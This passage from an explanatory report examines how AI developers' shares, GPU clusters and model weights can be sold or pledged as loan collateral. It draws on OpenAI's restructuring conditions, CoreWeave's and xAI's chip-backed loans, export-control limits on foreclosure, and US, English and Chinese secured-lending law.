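OpenAI reorganised that October. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI gave undertakings to both. Delaware's published conditions include these:

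- Only the Foundation may appoint the corporation's directors, and it may also remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee may halt the release of a model.
- OpenAI must notify the attorney general in advance of significant changes to its governance.

California obtained similar commitments, including one that OpenAI would remain in the state.

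An investor that bought all the shares except the Foundation's would be entitled to most of the profits but could not choose any directors. To control the weights, it would need the Foundation to give up its special rights, and the attorneys general would probably object if that harmed the charitable mission.

These conditions do not forbid OpenAI to sell or license its weights, but they determine who decides and, on safety questions, what the directors may consider. OpenAI would still be bound by its undertakings to the attorneys general if someone bought its shares, but someone who received only a copy of the weights would have made no such undertakings.

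Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also limits what a buyer could obtain. Under the agreement announced with the reorganisation, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's products and models, including model weights, until 2032. These rights extend to anything developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most valuable work). Microsoft's access to confidential research methods ends by 2030 at the latest.

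In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, which lets OpenAI grant comparable rights to others. Microsoft's rights still run until 2032, so anyone who acquired OpenAI before then would share its technology with Microsoft. It is unclear from the companies' announcements whether Microsoft could object to a sale or transfer its rights to a buyer of its own AI business.

### Which safety duties follow the model

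Developers of the largest models are now legally required to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These duties stay with the company when its shares are sold, and the sale can increase them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was above 500 million dollars in the previous year. A small developer can exceed that threshold by being part of a larger group, even if its model has not changed.

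A sale of the weights alone is harder to classify. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that buys the finished weights did not train the model, so the definition does not appear to cover it until it starts comparable training of its own.

New York's legislature anticipated this gap. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed in June 2025, made anyone who received "full intellectual property rights" in a model its responsible developer if the seller kept none of those rights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, and amendments in March 2026 brought much of it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A buyer in New York needs to check whether the amended Act keeps the transfer rule, because if only the California definition applies, someone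 who bought only the weights would fall outside the Act.

The 2025 wording also had two weaknesses. It assumed that weights carry intellectual property rights that a seller can hand over, which is uncertain, as explained earlier. It also did not cover licence-and-hire deals, because the original developer keeps its rights. The duties would stay with a company that might have lost most of the engineers who could carry them out, while the licensee, with a full copy of the weights, would owe nothing under the clause.

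The EU's AI Act places similar duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose a company buys the weights of a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold for becoming a provider is then 2 × 10²⁵, so the company would become one if it fine-tuned the model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, but not with 1.5 × 10²⁵. As a provider, it would also have to assess and reduce systemic risk and report serious incidents, because the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. If the buyer cannot find out how much compute the original training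 used, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

It is less clear whether a buyer that sells access to the unmodified model under its own name becomes the model's provider. The buyer did not develop the model, and "has it developed" more naturally describes a company that commissions one. The Act makes a company the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, but it has no matching rule for general-purpose models. The buyer and seller can agree by contract on who will keep the documentation and answer the regulator, but the contract would not bind the Commission.

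## Pledging chips as security for a loan

A company can raise money without selling chips or equity by pledging its chips as security for a loan. It keeps using the chips, but the lender may take and sell them if the company stops paying. According to *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026), chips now secure tens of billions of dollars of debt. The lender's right is worth only what someone will pay to own or run the chips after a default, and export controls limit who may do so.

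### From agreement to foreclosure

Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every American state has adopted with small variations, governs loans secured by chips. The borrower signs an agreement describing the property it pledges, called the collateral. Once the lender has advanced money or committed to do so, it has a security interest in whatever collateral the borrower owns. The agreement can also cover chips the borrower buys later, which suits a cloud company whose servers arrive in batches.

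The lender must then perfect its interest, which makes it effective against other creditors, usually by filing a short public notice in the state where the borrower is incorporated. A Delaware company's notice is filed in Delaware even if its servers are in Texas. The first lender to file generally has first claim, though a supplier that sells servers on credit can take priority by filing within 20 days of delivery. If the lender never files and the borrower goes bankrupt, the lender usually shares what is left with the unsecured creditors.

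If a cloud company sells a pledged server without the lender's permission, the buyer normally takes it subject to the lender's claim, even if the buyer didn't know about the loan. Customers who buy from a dealer's ordinary stock are protected. A buyer of 500 used H100s from a cloud company should therefore search the register in the seller's home state.

After a default, the lender can foreclose by taking the collateral and selling it. It can take the collateral without a court order if it does not breach the peace, but data centres are locked and guarded, so in practice it needs a court order or the building owner's permission to enter. Article 9 also allows the lender to disable equipment and sell it on site. The sale must be commercially reasonable, and the lender must give notice. Ten days' notice is enough for a business loan. The proceeds go first to the costs of foreclosure, then to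 the debt, then to any lower-ranking lenders, and the borrower gets what is left. If the proceeds don't cover the costs and the debt, the borrower owes the difference, unless the lender has agreed to recover only from the collateral.

The lender may bid at a public auction. It can buy at a private sale only if such goods usually trade on a recognised market or have widely published standard prices. Used clusters probably don't meet either condition. McNulty found little more than one rental index, launched in 2024, and a start-up planning an exchange, whereas aircraft have certified appraisers and a market dating back to the 1970s. A lender that wants to keep the chips therefore has to hold a public auction and bid, or persuade the borrower to give them up in place of repaying the debt.

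A bankruptcy filing automatically stops lenders from seizing the borrower's property, including pledged chips, until the court allows it.

### CoreWeave's loan for the Meta contract

CoreWeave, an American cloud company, signed what it called the largest chip-backed loan of its kind on 30 March 2026. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, names the borrower as CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, a special-purpose company set up to hold particular assets and the debt secured on them. The borrower can draw up to $8.5 billion in instalments until June 2027, mainly to buy servers for one customer contract, and must repay by 31 March 2032. The customer is Meta, whose contracts are worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). An Article 9 filing lasts five years, so one made at signing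 would lapse in March 2031, a year before the loan is due. To keep their priority, the lenders would have to renew the filing in the six months before it lapses.

The borrower pledged substantially all its assets, and its holding company pledged all its shares in the borrower. The shares may be the more useful collateral because the lenders can sell them to transfer the servers, the leases and the customer contract with Meta together, provided that the leases and the contract survive a change of owner. A buyer of the servers alone would have to find its own building, power and customers.

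The arrangement also separates these servers from the rest of CoreWeave. The parent company guarantees the loan only in the case of certain "bad acts". *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, an investment newsletter that recommends betting against CoreWeave's unsecured debt, lists these as fraud, deliberate damage, misuse of the collateral and pushing the borrower into bankruptcy. If Meta stopped paying and the chips sold for too little to repay the loan, the lenders would bear the loss.

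From mid-2027 the borrower must keep a debt service coverage ratio of at least 1.15, so its available cash must be at least 1.15 times the loan payments due. According to the newsletter, it may pay profits to its parent, CoreWeave, only if it projects a ratio of at least 1.20. If 100 million dollars fell due and the borrower had 117 million, it would not be in default, but it could not pay profits to CoreWeave. The borrower must also keep its cash if CoreWeave goes bankrupt, or if a breach of the Meta contract is serious enough to let either side end it.

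CoreWeave borrowed another $3.1 billion that May through a different special-purpose company. The structure was similar, but the customers had weaker credit. The interest margin rose from 2.25 to 4.50 percentage points over SOFR, the benchmark overnight rate, which adds about $70 million a year in interest if the loan is fully drawn. Friedman concludes in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* that lenders rely on customers' ability to pay, and that the chips only limit the loss if the customers fail. He accepts that part of the increase may come from selling the second loan more widely, but his main point seems right, because the May loan cost more even though the parent and some subsidiaries guaranteed it.

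### What CoreWeave may not do with the servers

CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for the May loan shows how lenders keep hold of chips that the borrower uses every day. It restricts the borrower and its subsidiaries in several ways:

- They may not pledge their property to anyone else, apart from listed exceptions.
- They may sell worn-out or surplus equipment in the ordinary course of business, but not GPU servers, however old.
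- They may transfer servers only among the companies that are bound by the loan.
- They may not assign their interest in the main customer contracts and data-centre leases, except as the agreement allows.

Breaking one of these bans is an immediate event of default, whereas the borrower has 30 days to fix a failure to hand over documents. After a default, the lenders can demand immediate repayment of the whole loan and enforce their security. A change in control of the borrower is also an event of default, so a buyer of the business would have to deal with the lenders first.

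The lenders deal less directly with moves of servers between the borrower's sites than with sales. The borrower must give them the serial numbers of the racks within 60 days of each borrowing, and must try to pass on any list it receives of the individual chips. When it leases space in a new data centre, it has 120 days to seek an agreement between the landlord and the lenders' agent on access to the equipment. Without one, a landlord who is owed rent could block the lenders from reaching their collateral.

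A weights file would defeat most of these precautions, because a serial number cannot show how many copies exist.

### xAI and the Colossus data centre

In June 2025 Morgan Stanley arranged 5 billion dollars of debt for Elon Musk's xAI, at interest of up to 12.5 per cent. The collateral included Colossus, xAI's data centre near Memphis, with about 200,000 GPUs. McNulty describes an unusual remedy in which the lenders could take over Colossus and rent it to other AI companies until they had recovered their money. This would save them from having to sell the GPUs into a market that might not have enough buyers.

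The lenders would, however, have had to run the cluster. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, and McNulty calculates from the chip failures among them that about 9 per cent of GPUs fail each year. At Colossus that would mean about 50 GPU failures a day. The staff who know which racks overheat are not part of the collateral and can resign. *AI Compute Infrastructure*, by the credit rating agency KBRA, lists the ease of replacing the operator among the points that lenders should assess.

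The lenders never had to use the right. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI repaid the debt that year.

xAI planned a different structure for its second site, Colossus 2. A special-purpose company would buy the chips with roughly 7.5 billion dollars of equity and 12.5 billion of debt, then lease them to xAI for five years. If the whole 20 billion went on chips, their value could fall by 37.5 per cent before they were worth less than the original debt. The leasing company would own the chips, so if xAI went bankrupt, xAI would have to keep paying rent or return them, assuming the court treated the deal as a genuine lease and not a disguised loan.

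### Zankore's undrawn loan

Foreclosing on chips outside the United States may require an American licence. Indonesia is one of the five countries where the November 2026 rule requires a licence for most shipments and transfers of advanced chips. In September the Indonesian cloud company Zankore signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion to buy Nvidia chips. By early December it had drawn none of the money, according to The Jakarta Post's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). Citigroup, ING and other lenders were asking whether the chips could lawfully go to Indonesia, and what would happen if Washington delayed, refused or withdrew a licence.

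The new rule explains only part of the delay. Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls* adds that Nvidia had not settled the terms of its promise to buy unsold capacity, and that Zankore had not approved the final financial model. Banks had thought the deal safe because all of Zankore's customers were American. But the exemption for American recipients does not seem to cover the deal, because the company that would receive and run the chips is Indonesian.

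Lenders may refuse to release funds until the borrower shows them a licence, according to Manoj Purush, a Singapore lawyer quoted in The Jakarta Post. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises lenders to treat a breach of the export rules as an event of default. The regulations also forbid anyone to finance a transaction in controlled items if they know it involves a violation, so lenders have their own reason to check.

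### A default in Jakarta

Suppose a company like Zankore has received a licence, borrowed the money and installed 4,000 H200 chips in Jakarta, and then defaults. The table shows what the American rules would probably require for each of the lenders' options.

| Step | American licence |
|---|---|
| The lenders register their security | No, because the chips stay with the same user |
| The lenders take over the borrower's shares and keep it running | Probably not, unless its new ultimate parent is in a restricted country such as China |
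| The lenders take ownership of the chips and leave them switched off | Unclear |
| A Singaporean operator takes over the chips | Yes, as a new end user |
| An American operator takes them over | No, but someone must report the transfer |
| A company in Jakarta buys them | Yes, unless its ultimate parent is American |
| A German company buys them for use in Frankfurt | Generally not, if it does not serve Chinese customers on a large scale |
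| The lenders rent more than 757 of them to Chinese companies | Yes |

The third row is doubtful because it is unclear whether the chips have a new end use or end user. A bank that owns idle chips in a locked room can argue that it is not using them. BIS could answer that the borrower was the approved user and no longer has them. No known published guidance settles the point. The original licence might also restrict later transfers, including those the table shows as free.

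The lenders cannot rely on the transition period that runs to 17 February 2027. According to Trading Center's *Nvidia, Reuters segnala lo stop alla sindacazione di una linea*, BIS has explained that the period covers certain remote access that was already under way and generally does not cover physical exports or transfers.

Indonesian law can add to the delay. A Delaware filing alone does not give the lenders a right that an Indonesian court will enforce, so they would also register their security in Indonesia. Since a 2020 Constitutional Court ruling, a lender with the usual form of security over movable goods has had to go to court if the borrower disputes the default and refuses to hand over the goods.

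Suppose the company owes 100 million dollars when it defaults, and its chips would then sell for 28,000 dollars each, or 112 million in total. Each month of delay lowers the resale price by 3 per cent, adds 0.8 million dollars in interest to the debt, and costs the lenders 1 million dollars to keep the chips in the data centre. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Months until sale | Sale price | After data-centre costs | Owed | Result for the lenders |
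|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112.0 | 112.0 | 100.0 | Repaid, with 12.0 left over |
| 3 | 102.2 | 99.2 | 102.4 | 3.2 short |
| 6 | 93.3 | 87.3 | 104.8 | 17.5 short |
| 12 | 77.7 | 65.7 | 109.6 | 43.9 short |

Most of the lenders' shortfall comes from the falling price of the chips. If the price held steady, they would still recover everything after six months, with 1.2 million dollars to spare. They would also do much better if the chips kept running. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, with customers using four-fifths of the capacity, 4,000 chips bring in about 4.7 million dollars a month. That is 28 million dollars over six months before staff costs, which would more than cover the shortfall of 17.5 million.

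The lenders' best protection is therefore an operator who can take over the chips at once without a licence. They could name an American company as that operator in the loan documents and obtain the data-centre owner's consent when they sign. A lender that starts looking for an operator after the default may have to choose between waiting for a licence and selling the chips cheaply to someone who doesn't need one.

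### How long chips keep their value

The 3 per cent monthly fall is an assumption, and nobody has a reliable figure to replace it. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that the company's A100 chips, launched in 2020, were still running at full capacity. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had joked about the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, that once the newer Blackwell chips shipped in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away".

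A chip can be in constant use and still lose most of its resale value, because buyers compare its output and electricity use with those of newer models. This loss matters less to an owner with a long customer contract, who mainly needs the chip to work, than to a lender that has to sell it after a default.

Lenders have reacted to the uncertainty by limiting the length and size of their loans. The CoreWeave and Zankore loans run for five or six years. An article on Mondaq recommends shorter maturities, higher interest and lower advance rates (the share of the purchase price a lender will finance). At a rate of 60 per cent, a lender would lend 96 million dollars against chips that cost 160 million. Mike Arougheti, who runs the private lender Ares, said in September 2026 that nobody had been able to tell him "what the depreciation curve looks like", as Chuang and Liu reported the following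 month. He added that chip loans usually paid only one or two percentage points more than other AI infrastructure lending.

In the Zankore deal, Nvidia agreed in principle to a six-year contract to buy up to 100 megawatts of unsold capacity. It made a similar promise to GMI Cloud, a California company that runs data centres in Asia, and has offered some customers support for the chips' residual value (what they will be worth when the loan ends). Such promises are better evidence that the chips will hold their value than a remark to investors, because Nvidia loses money if it is wrong. But Nvidia also profits from selling the chips and, under these deals, shares in the cloud companies' revenue, so it could make money overall even if the chips lost value quickly.

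The guarantees are also likely to be weakest when lenders need them most. If demand for computing power collapsed, many cloud companies would turn to Nvidia for support at once, just as its own sales fell. S&P has already warned that it may cut Nvidia's credit rating over management and governance concerns.

CoreWeave's later borrowing shows roughly how much lenders charge for the risk. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) describes an August 2026 loan of about five years, backed by customer contracts that end before the debt is due. CoreWeave can renew those contracts or find new customers, so the lenders depend on what the chips will earn when they are several years old. They charged 5.50 percentage points over SOFR, one point more than on the May loan, which had the same ratings from Moody's and Fitch. Market changes between the two dates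 may explain some of the difference.

Credit tightened unevenly in the autumn. In October banks were entering the Asian market for chip loans, which private funds had dominated, and Chuang and Liu expected them to demand more cautious forecasts and larger cash reserves. The banks arranging Zankore's loan missed their end-of-October target for sharing it among other lenders. HSBC later sold 300 million dollars of debt linked to an Oracle data centre in New Mexico at a discount of about 15 per cent, according to World Journal's *Nvidia背書 31億美元AI晶片聯貸案仍卡關*. Yet Asia-Pacific borrowers had raised 36.9 billion dollars for data centres by 2 December, 45 per cent more than in 2025.

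These events provide little evidence of how quickly chips wear out or go out of date, because Zankore's lenders were worried about licences and an unfinished contract, and HSBC's loan concerned a data centre. The strongest evidence on chip life will come from the first large default, when someone has to sell thousands of used chips at a publicly visible price. Until then, a five-year loan looks reasonable if a creditworthy customer has promised to pay for the whole period, and considerably riskier if the contract ends after two years.

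### Pledging rented capacity and cloud credits

Many AI developers own no chips and instead contract with a cloud provider for capacity. Article 9 generally lets them pledge their rights under that contract, even if the contract prohibits assigning them. But Article 9 does not require the provider to recognise the lender, serve it or accept a replacement customer.

Suppose a start-up prepays $20 million for a year's use of a cloud company's H100s, pledges the contract to a lender, and then fails. The lender cannot use the chips or sell the remaining months to another developer on its own. If the provider agrees to a sale, or a bankruptcy court approves one, the lender has a claim on the proceeds. Otherwise, the collateral loses value each day as the prepaid time runs out.

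A lender can avoid this by getting the provider's consent when it makes the loan. At least one customer contract behind CoreWeave's May loan lets the customer pass capacity to a third party in some circumstances. If CoreWeave has a say in this, so do its lenders, whose consent is automatic unless they object within five business days. A lender to a customer with such a contract might be able to sell the customer's right to that capacity.

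The provider's right to payment under the same contract makes far better collateral. Article 9 overrides most bans on pledging a right to payment, and once the lender notifies the customer, the customer must pay the lender directly. Under China's Civil Code, a ban on assigning a money claim similarly does not bind third parties. The customer can still refuse to pay for capacity it never received, so the lender depends on somebody keeping the servers running.

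Cloud credits are usually worth almost nothing to a lender. The terms of the promotional credits that providers give start-ups normally forbid transfer and set an expiry date, as Amazon's do. Long-term server reservations are more promising, because Amazon lets customers resell some of them. However, the account holder has to make the sale, so the lender would need the borrower's cooperation or a court order. If a customer has prepaid in cash and the contract promises a refund of any unused balance, a lender can take security over the refund, which is an ordinary debt.

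## Pledging model weights as security for a loan

A developer that rents all its computing power has no chips to pledge, and its model may be its most valuable asset. Under American law, it can pledge the weights much as a cloud company pledges servers, with a signed agreement and a short public notice. Enforcing the pledge after a default is harder, because the lender has to obtain the file, keep it secret and sell it while the borrower may still have copies.

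A Delaware start-up might train a private model to read medical scans, license copies of the weights to some hospital groups, give others access over a network, and borrow $40 million with the weights as collateral.

### Registering the security

Under Article 9, weights are general intangibles, the residual category for personal property that fits nowhere else. The category expressly includes software, so a lender doesn't have to decide whether weights are a computer program. The lender perfects its interest by filing a notice in Delaware, as it would for servers.

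The loan documents must still describe the collateral properly. *Lending and Taking Security in the United States* (Ridley and Silnicki, 2025) explains that a security agreement may refer to a whole category, but that "all assets" is too vague, even though lenders commonly use that phrase in the public notice. A careful lender would also list the checkpoints, the code that runs the model and all later versions. If the agreement covers future property, a version the start-up fine-tunes next year automatically becomes collateral.

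The start-up can pledge only the rights it has, so doubts about who owns the weights affect the lender too. According to an article on Canadian law published by Mondaq, a security interest may not attach to AI-generated work in which the borrower has no rights. In *Perfecting Security Interests in Intellectual Property*, Helgoth and Christensen (2026) are less doubtful about American law, under which they think the interest may attach if borrower and lender agree that the material is property in which the borrower has rights. But an agreement between two parties cannot create property rights enforceable against everyone else. The lender's best protection is the trade secret in the weights. The start-up would destroy it by publishing them, so the loan agreement should forbid publication.

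If a thief copies the weights, the start-up's claim for damages should count as proceeds of the collateral, so the lender has a claim on the money. If the theft happened before the loan, the agreement must describe the damages claim specifically to cover it under Article 9.

A different rule applies to registered copyrights. In *In re Peregrine Entertainment* (1990), a bank had lent against a film library and filed notices in three states, but not at the US Copyright Office. A federal court in California held that only a federal recording would have perfected the bank's interest in the registered copyrights, so the bankrupt borrower could set that interest aside. The Ninth Circuit limited the rule to registered works in *In re World Auxiliary Power* (2002). A company that designed aircraft modifications had never registered its copyrights, and Silicon Valley Bank's state filing was enough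 to protect its interest against a later buyer.

*Value and Risk Considerations for Intellectual Property Collateral* (Assmus, Goodstein and Wang, 2022) accordingly advises a state filing for unregistered copyrights. Ridley and Silnicki agree that this is the general view but call the law unsettled, because the Ninth Circuit's ruling binds only federal courts in the western states. Few developers have a reason to register weights, but the start-up might well register the program that hospitals use to view the results. A lender with only a Delaware filing could then lose its claim to that copyright. To guard against this, the lender can ask for notice before any registration and record its interest both in Delaware and at the Copyright Office.

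### Why the rules for digital assets do not fit

American states have been adding Article 12, which covers digital assets such as bitcoin, to the Uniform Commercial Code. New York's version took effect on 3 June 2026. As Morgan Lewis' *New York Adopts 2022 UCC Amendments* (2026) explains, a lender that gains "control" of a qualifying asset ranks ahead of one that only filed a notice, even if the notice came first.

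The New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (2026) sets out a demanding definition of control. The electronic record, or the system that holds it, must give a person the power to enjoy substantially all of the record's benefit, and the exclusive power to keep others from that benefit and to transfer control. The holder of a bitcoin's private key meets this definition because no one else can spend the coin on the network.

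A developer could argue that the weights pass this test too if its only copy is on a locked server. The statute presumes that anyone who has such powers has them exclusively, and it lets people share them. But the locks protect only that copy, so nothing in the file or the server would stop someone who obtained another copy from enjoying the model's full benefit. A transfer also fails the test, because the start-up could send the weights to its lender and keep using them. The American Bar Association (2022) noted that the draft amendments do not cover a record that nobody can control in this sense.

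Encryption does not solve the problem. Suppose the start-up encrypts the weights so that opening them takes two keys, keeps one key and gives the other to the lender. Under the statute, the lender's power is not exclusive if it can act only together with the borrower. The start-up also needs a decrypted copy to serve its hospitals. Issuing a blockchain token that represents the weights would not help much either. The lender could control the token, but Morgan Lewis cautions that owning a token does not necessarily confer rights in the underlying asset.

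The lender therefore has to perfect its interest in the weights by filing. Keeping a hard drive with the weights in its vault would perfect its interest only in the drive. No later lender can take priority by gaining control, so if nobody else has filed against the start-up in Delaware, a lender that files now should rank first.

The start-up's customers are a bigger risk to the lender. Article 9 protects a customer that obtains a non-exclusive licence in the ordinary course of the licensor's business, even if the customer knows about the loan. If the start-up grants such licences to 30 hospital groups, they all survive foreclosure. The lender can limit the number of licences in the loan agreement, but a hospital that does not know of the limit is still protected.

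### England and China

English law has traditionally treated a pledge as a handover of goods, and the Court of Appeal has refused to extend a similar form of security, the lien, to data. A lien lets someone who has worked on another person's property keep it until they are paid. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a company that managed a magazine publisher's subscriber database claimed a lien over the data during a dispute about fees, and refused to release it until the publisher paid. The court held that a lien requires possession, and that nobody can possess something intangible.

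An English contractor that fine-tunes a developer's model could not claim a lien over the new weights either. The 2025 Act on digital assets does not reverse the decision, because it allows new kinds of personal property but does not provide that anyone can possess them.

An English developer can instead grant a charge, which does not require possession. The charge must go on the public register at Companies House within 21 days, or it will be void against a liquidator and other secured creditors. If it covers the developer's whole business, the lender can usually appoint an administrator to run the company after a default. This suits a model because the staff, contracts and weights stay together.

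China's Civil Code lists the rights that a company may pledge. The list includes intellectual property such as trademarks, patents and copyrights, but does not mention trade secrets. A lender could argue that trade secrets qualify because the Code elsewhere counts them as intellectual property, though a court might still refuse the pledge. Once intellectual property is validly pledged, the owner may not license it to others without the lender's agreement. A Chinese lender would therefore start with more protection against new licences than an American one.

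### When somebody else owns the model

Many companies build on a model they have licensed. If the start-up had instead fine-tuned a larger developer's private model under a licence that forbids assignment, a pledge of "all general intangibles" would include that licence, and the developer might call the pledge a breach.

Section 9-408 of the Uniform Commercial Code stops a developer from ending a start-up's licence merely because the start-up has pledged it. Under New York's version, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 9-408*, a ban on assigning a licence has no effect to the extent that it would prevent a security interest from arising or make the pledge a default.

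The same section leaves the lender with very little to enforce. The lender may not use the licence, assign it to a buyer, or see the developer's trade secrets, which include the original weights. The developer does not have to recognise the lender's security interest. Fine-tuned weights usually contain most of the original model, so the lender could not safely sell those either. If the start-up had kept its changes as an adapter, a small separate file that modifies the original model, the lender could sell that file, but the only likely buyers would be companies that already have the developer's model.

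The lender's interest can still be worth something in a bankruptcy. If the developer consents to the transfer of its licence, and a buyer pays $12 million for the start-up's business, including $5 million for the licence, the lender has first claim on the $5 million. It would otherwise have to share that money with unsecured creditors.

New York's section overrides only contract terms, while the model text also overrides rules of law that restrict assignment. Neither can override federal law. If the licence covers copyrighted code, the developer might argue that federal copyright law forbids the pledge, and that argument might succeed.

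The fees that hospitals owe the start-up are much stronger collateral. Like a cloud provider's right to payment, they fall under section 9-406, which overrides a ban on assigning them and does not impose the limits that apply to licences. Lenders have long relied on income of this kind. Assmus and colleagues note that United Airlines pledged its frequent-flyer programme, including brands and member data, for a $5 billion loan in 2020. Banks regularly buy miles from such programmes to reward their cardholders, so the lenders were relying on that income as well as on what the brands would fetch at auction.

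### Foreclosing on a secret model

Return to the scan-reading model that the start-up trained itself. The start-up stops paying, and the lender decides to sell the weights.

To enforce its security, the lender first needs a copy of the weights. It could take a server from an unlocked room without a court order, but using an engineer's password without permission might break anti-hacking law. The loan agreement can require the borrower to hand over the file, and a court can order the borrower to comply. Even then, the file may be unusable. In *When It Rains, It Pours*, Kalnit and Smith distinguish the borrower's interest, which the lender may sell, from what the lender can deliver. They describe a bankrupt fitness brand whose trustee owned its main domain name but had no login for it. The trustee had to start a formal dispute to discover that a former employee had the credentials. A lender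 could face the same problem if an engineer left with the only key to an encrypted checkpoint.

Bidders will want to test the model, but the lender cannot take back the weights once a bidder has a copy. The lender can instead run the model on its own server and let bidders submit scans after they sign confidentiality agreements. It should limit the number of queries, or a bidder might collect enough answers to train a competing model and then drop out. Only the winner should receive the weights.

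The winning bidder buys the start-up's rights, subject to the hospitals' licences, and needs to know that the start-up has deleted its copies. Trade secret law may not protect the buyer if the start-up keeps them, because the start-up obtained the weights lawfully and might deny that it owes the buyer any duty of secrecy. The loan agreement should therefore include a promise, enforceable by the buyer, to delete the weights after a foreclosure sale. Because an insolvent company's promise is worth little, the buyer should also acquire the start-up's rights under its employees' confidentiality agreements. Those employees are the most likely to have a copy and to join a competitor.

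Because weights can be copied, the lender can grant several companies non-exclusive licences to the same model. Article 9 lets it license collateral as well as sell it. If one buyer would pay $42 million for the start-up's rights and five companies would each pay $9 million for a licence, licensing would bring in $45 million, $3 million more than a sale. But each licensee would pay less than a sole owner, and every extra copy makes a leak more likely.

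Export controls can reduce the number of bidders. An American lender could usually send this model to a buyer in Germany or China without a licence, though not to one in Cuba or to most companies on the Entity List. An auction would be harder under the Chinese rules. The October 2026 draft would require anyone auctioning a covered model to get a letter of intent from the authorities before discussing the price in substance with a foreign bidder.

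Delaying a sale is expensive for the lender, even though storing a few terabytes of weights costs almost nothing. Suppose the weights would sell for $60 million on the day of default, and newer models halve that price every six months. The price falls to $42.4 million after three months, $30 million after six and $15 million after a year. Ignoring interest and costs, the lender recovers its $40 million only if it sells within about three and a half months. If the price fell by 3 per cent a month, the rate assumed earlier for chips, the lender would have just over 13 months to sell.

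The halving is an assumption, and a specialised medical model might hold its value longer. But unlike chips, the start-up's weights could collapse in price within a day if a competitor published a better model for free. A lender worried about this would lend less. If it lent $20 million, it would have about nine and a half months to sell the weights before their price, falling at the assumed rate, no longer covered the loan.

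### Escrow, company shares and negative pledges

Lenders can add other protections to a security interest in the weights, or use them in its place.

| Arrangement | Can the lender get the file after a default? | Does it rank ahead of the developer's other creditors? |
|---|---|---|
| Security interest in the weights | Yes, but it may need a court order | Yes, if it filed first |
| Escrow alone | Yes, from the escrow agent | No |
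| Pledge of all the shares | Yes, by replacing the directors | No |
| Negative pledge | No | No |

In an escrow, a neutral agent keeps a copy of the weights and releases it if an agreed event, such as a default, occurs. Kalnit and Smith recommend escrow for source code, partly because the developers who understand a program may leave before the lender can sell it. For a model, the deposit should include the running code and instructions, and the agent should load and test the weights, since a corrupted file can be hard to tell from a good one. The start-up would have to make a new deposit after each important update.

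Escrow also creates another copy of the weights that someone could steal. If the escrow agent is in another country, the deposit may itself be an export. Escrow makes it easier to deliver the weights to a buyer, but it doesn't make them exclusive because it doesn't affect the other copies.

A pledge of shares avoids most of these difficulties. If the lender takes all the shares in the company that owns the weights, the weights can stay where they are, and the company keeps its staff and contracts unless a change-of-control clause applies. However, the company's creditors are paid before its shareholders. If the start-up owes suppliers $15 million and its business sells for $50 million, a lender with only the shares can receive at most $35 million. Lenders therefore often take security over both the shares and the assets, as CoreWeave's lenders did.

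How a lender secures its position also depends on the form of the company. For a corporation's shares, the lender can hold signed share certificates. Interests in a limited liability company are usually general intangibles, and members may have agreed not to pledge them. The Florida Bar Business Law Section's *Proposed Amendments to Fla. Stat. §§ 679.4061 & 679.4081* (2021), which proposed that Florida adopt a 2018 change to the model Code, explained that the change excluded such interests from the provisions that override bans on assignment. In states that have made the change, the lender needs the members' consent.

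Foreign lenders must also consider review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Making a secured loan to an American company does not normally trigger a review, but taking control of the company after a default can.

SoftBank's borrowing to fund its investment in OpenAI shows how hard it can be to borrow against an unlisted developer's shares. In April 2026, SoftBank asked lenders for $10 billion secured on its OpenAI shares, but they could not agree on what the shares were worth, according to TNW's *SoftBank seeks a second $10bn loan against its OpenAI stake*. SoftBank cut the target to $6 billion in May, then raised it back to $10 billion in July after offering its own guarantee. The loan closed by early August.

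Reports disagree on whether SoftBank pledged its OpenAI shares to the lenders. TNW calls the loan secured on the shares, and Huang (2026), in *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push*, calls it "backed by" the stake. But Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026) reports that the shares remain unpledged and that cash collateral and the guarantee protect the lenders instead. It adds that a large fall in the shares' value can oblige SoftBank to provide more collateral or repay early. Observer's account is later and more detailed, so it probably describes the final terms better.

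Observer contrasts this with SoftBank's $25 billion loan backed by pledged shares in the chip designer Arm, which trade on a stock exchange. The lenders have no claim on SoftBank itself.

Even a true pledge of SoftBank's OpenAI shares would have given lenders no control over OpenAI's weights, because SoftBank owns about 13 per cent of the company and only the OpenAI Foundation may appoint its directors.

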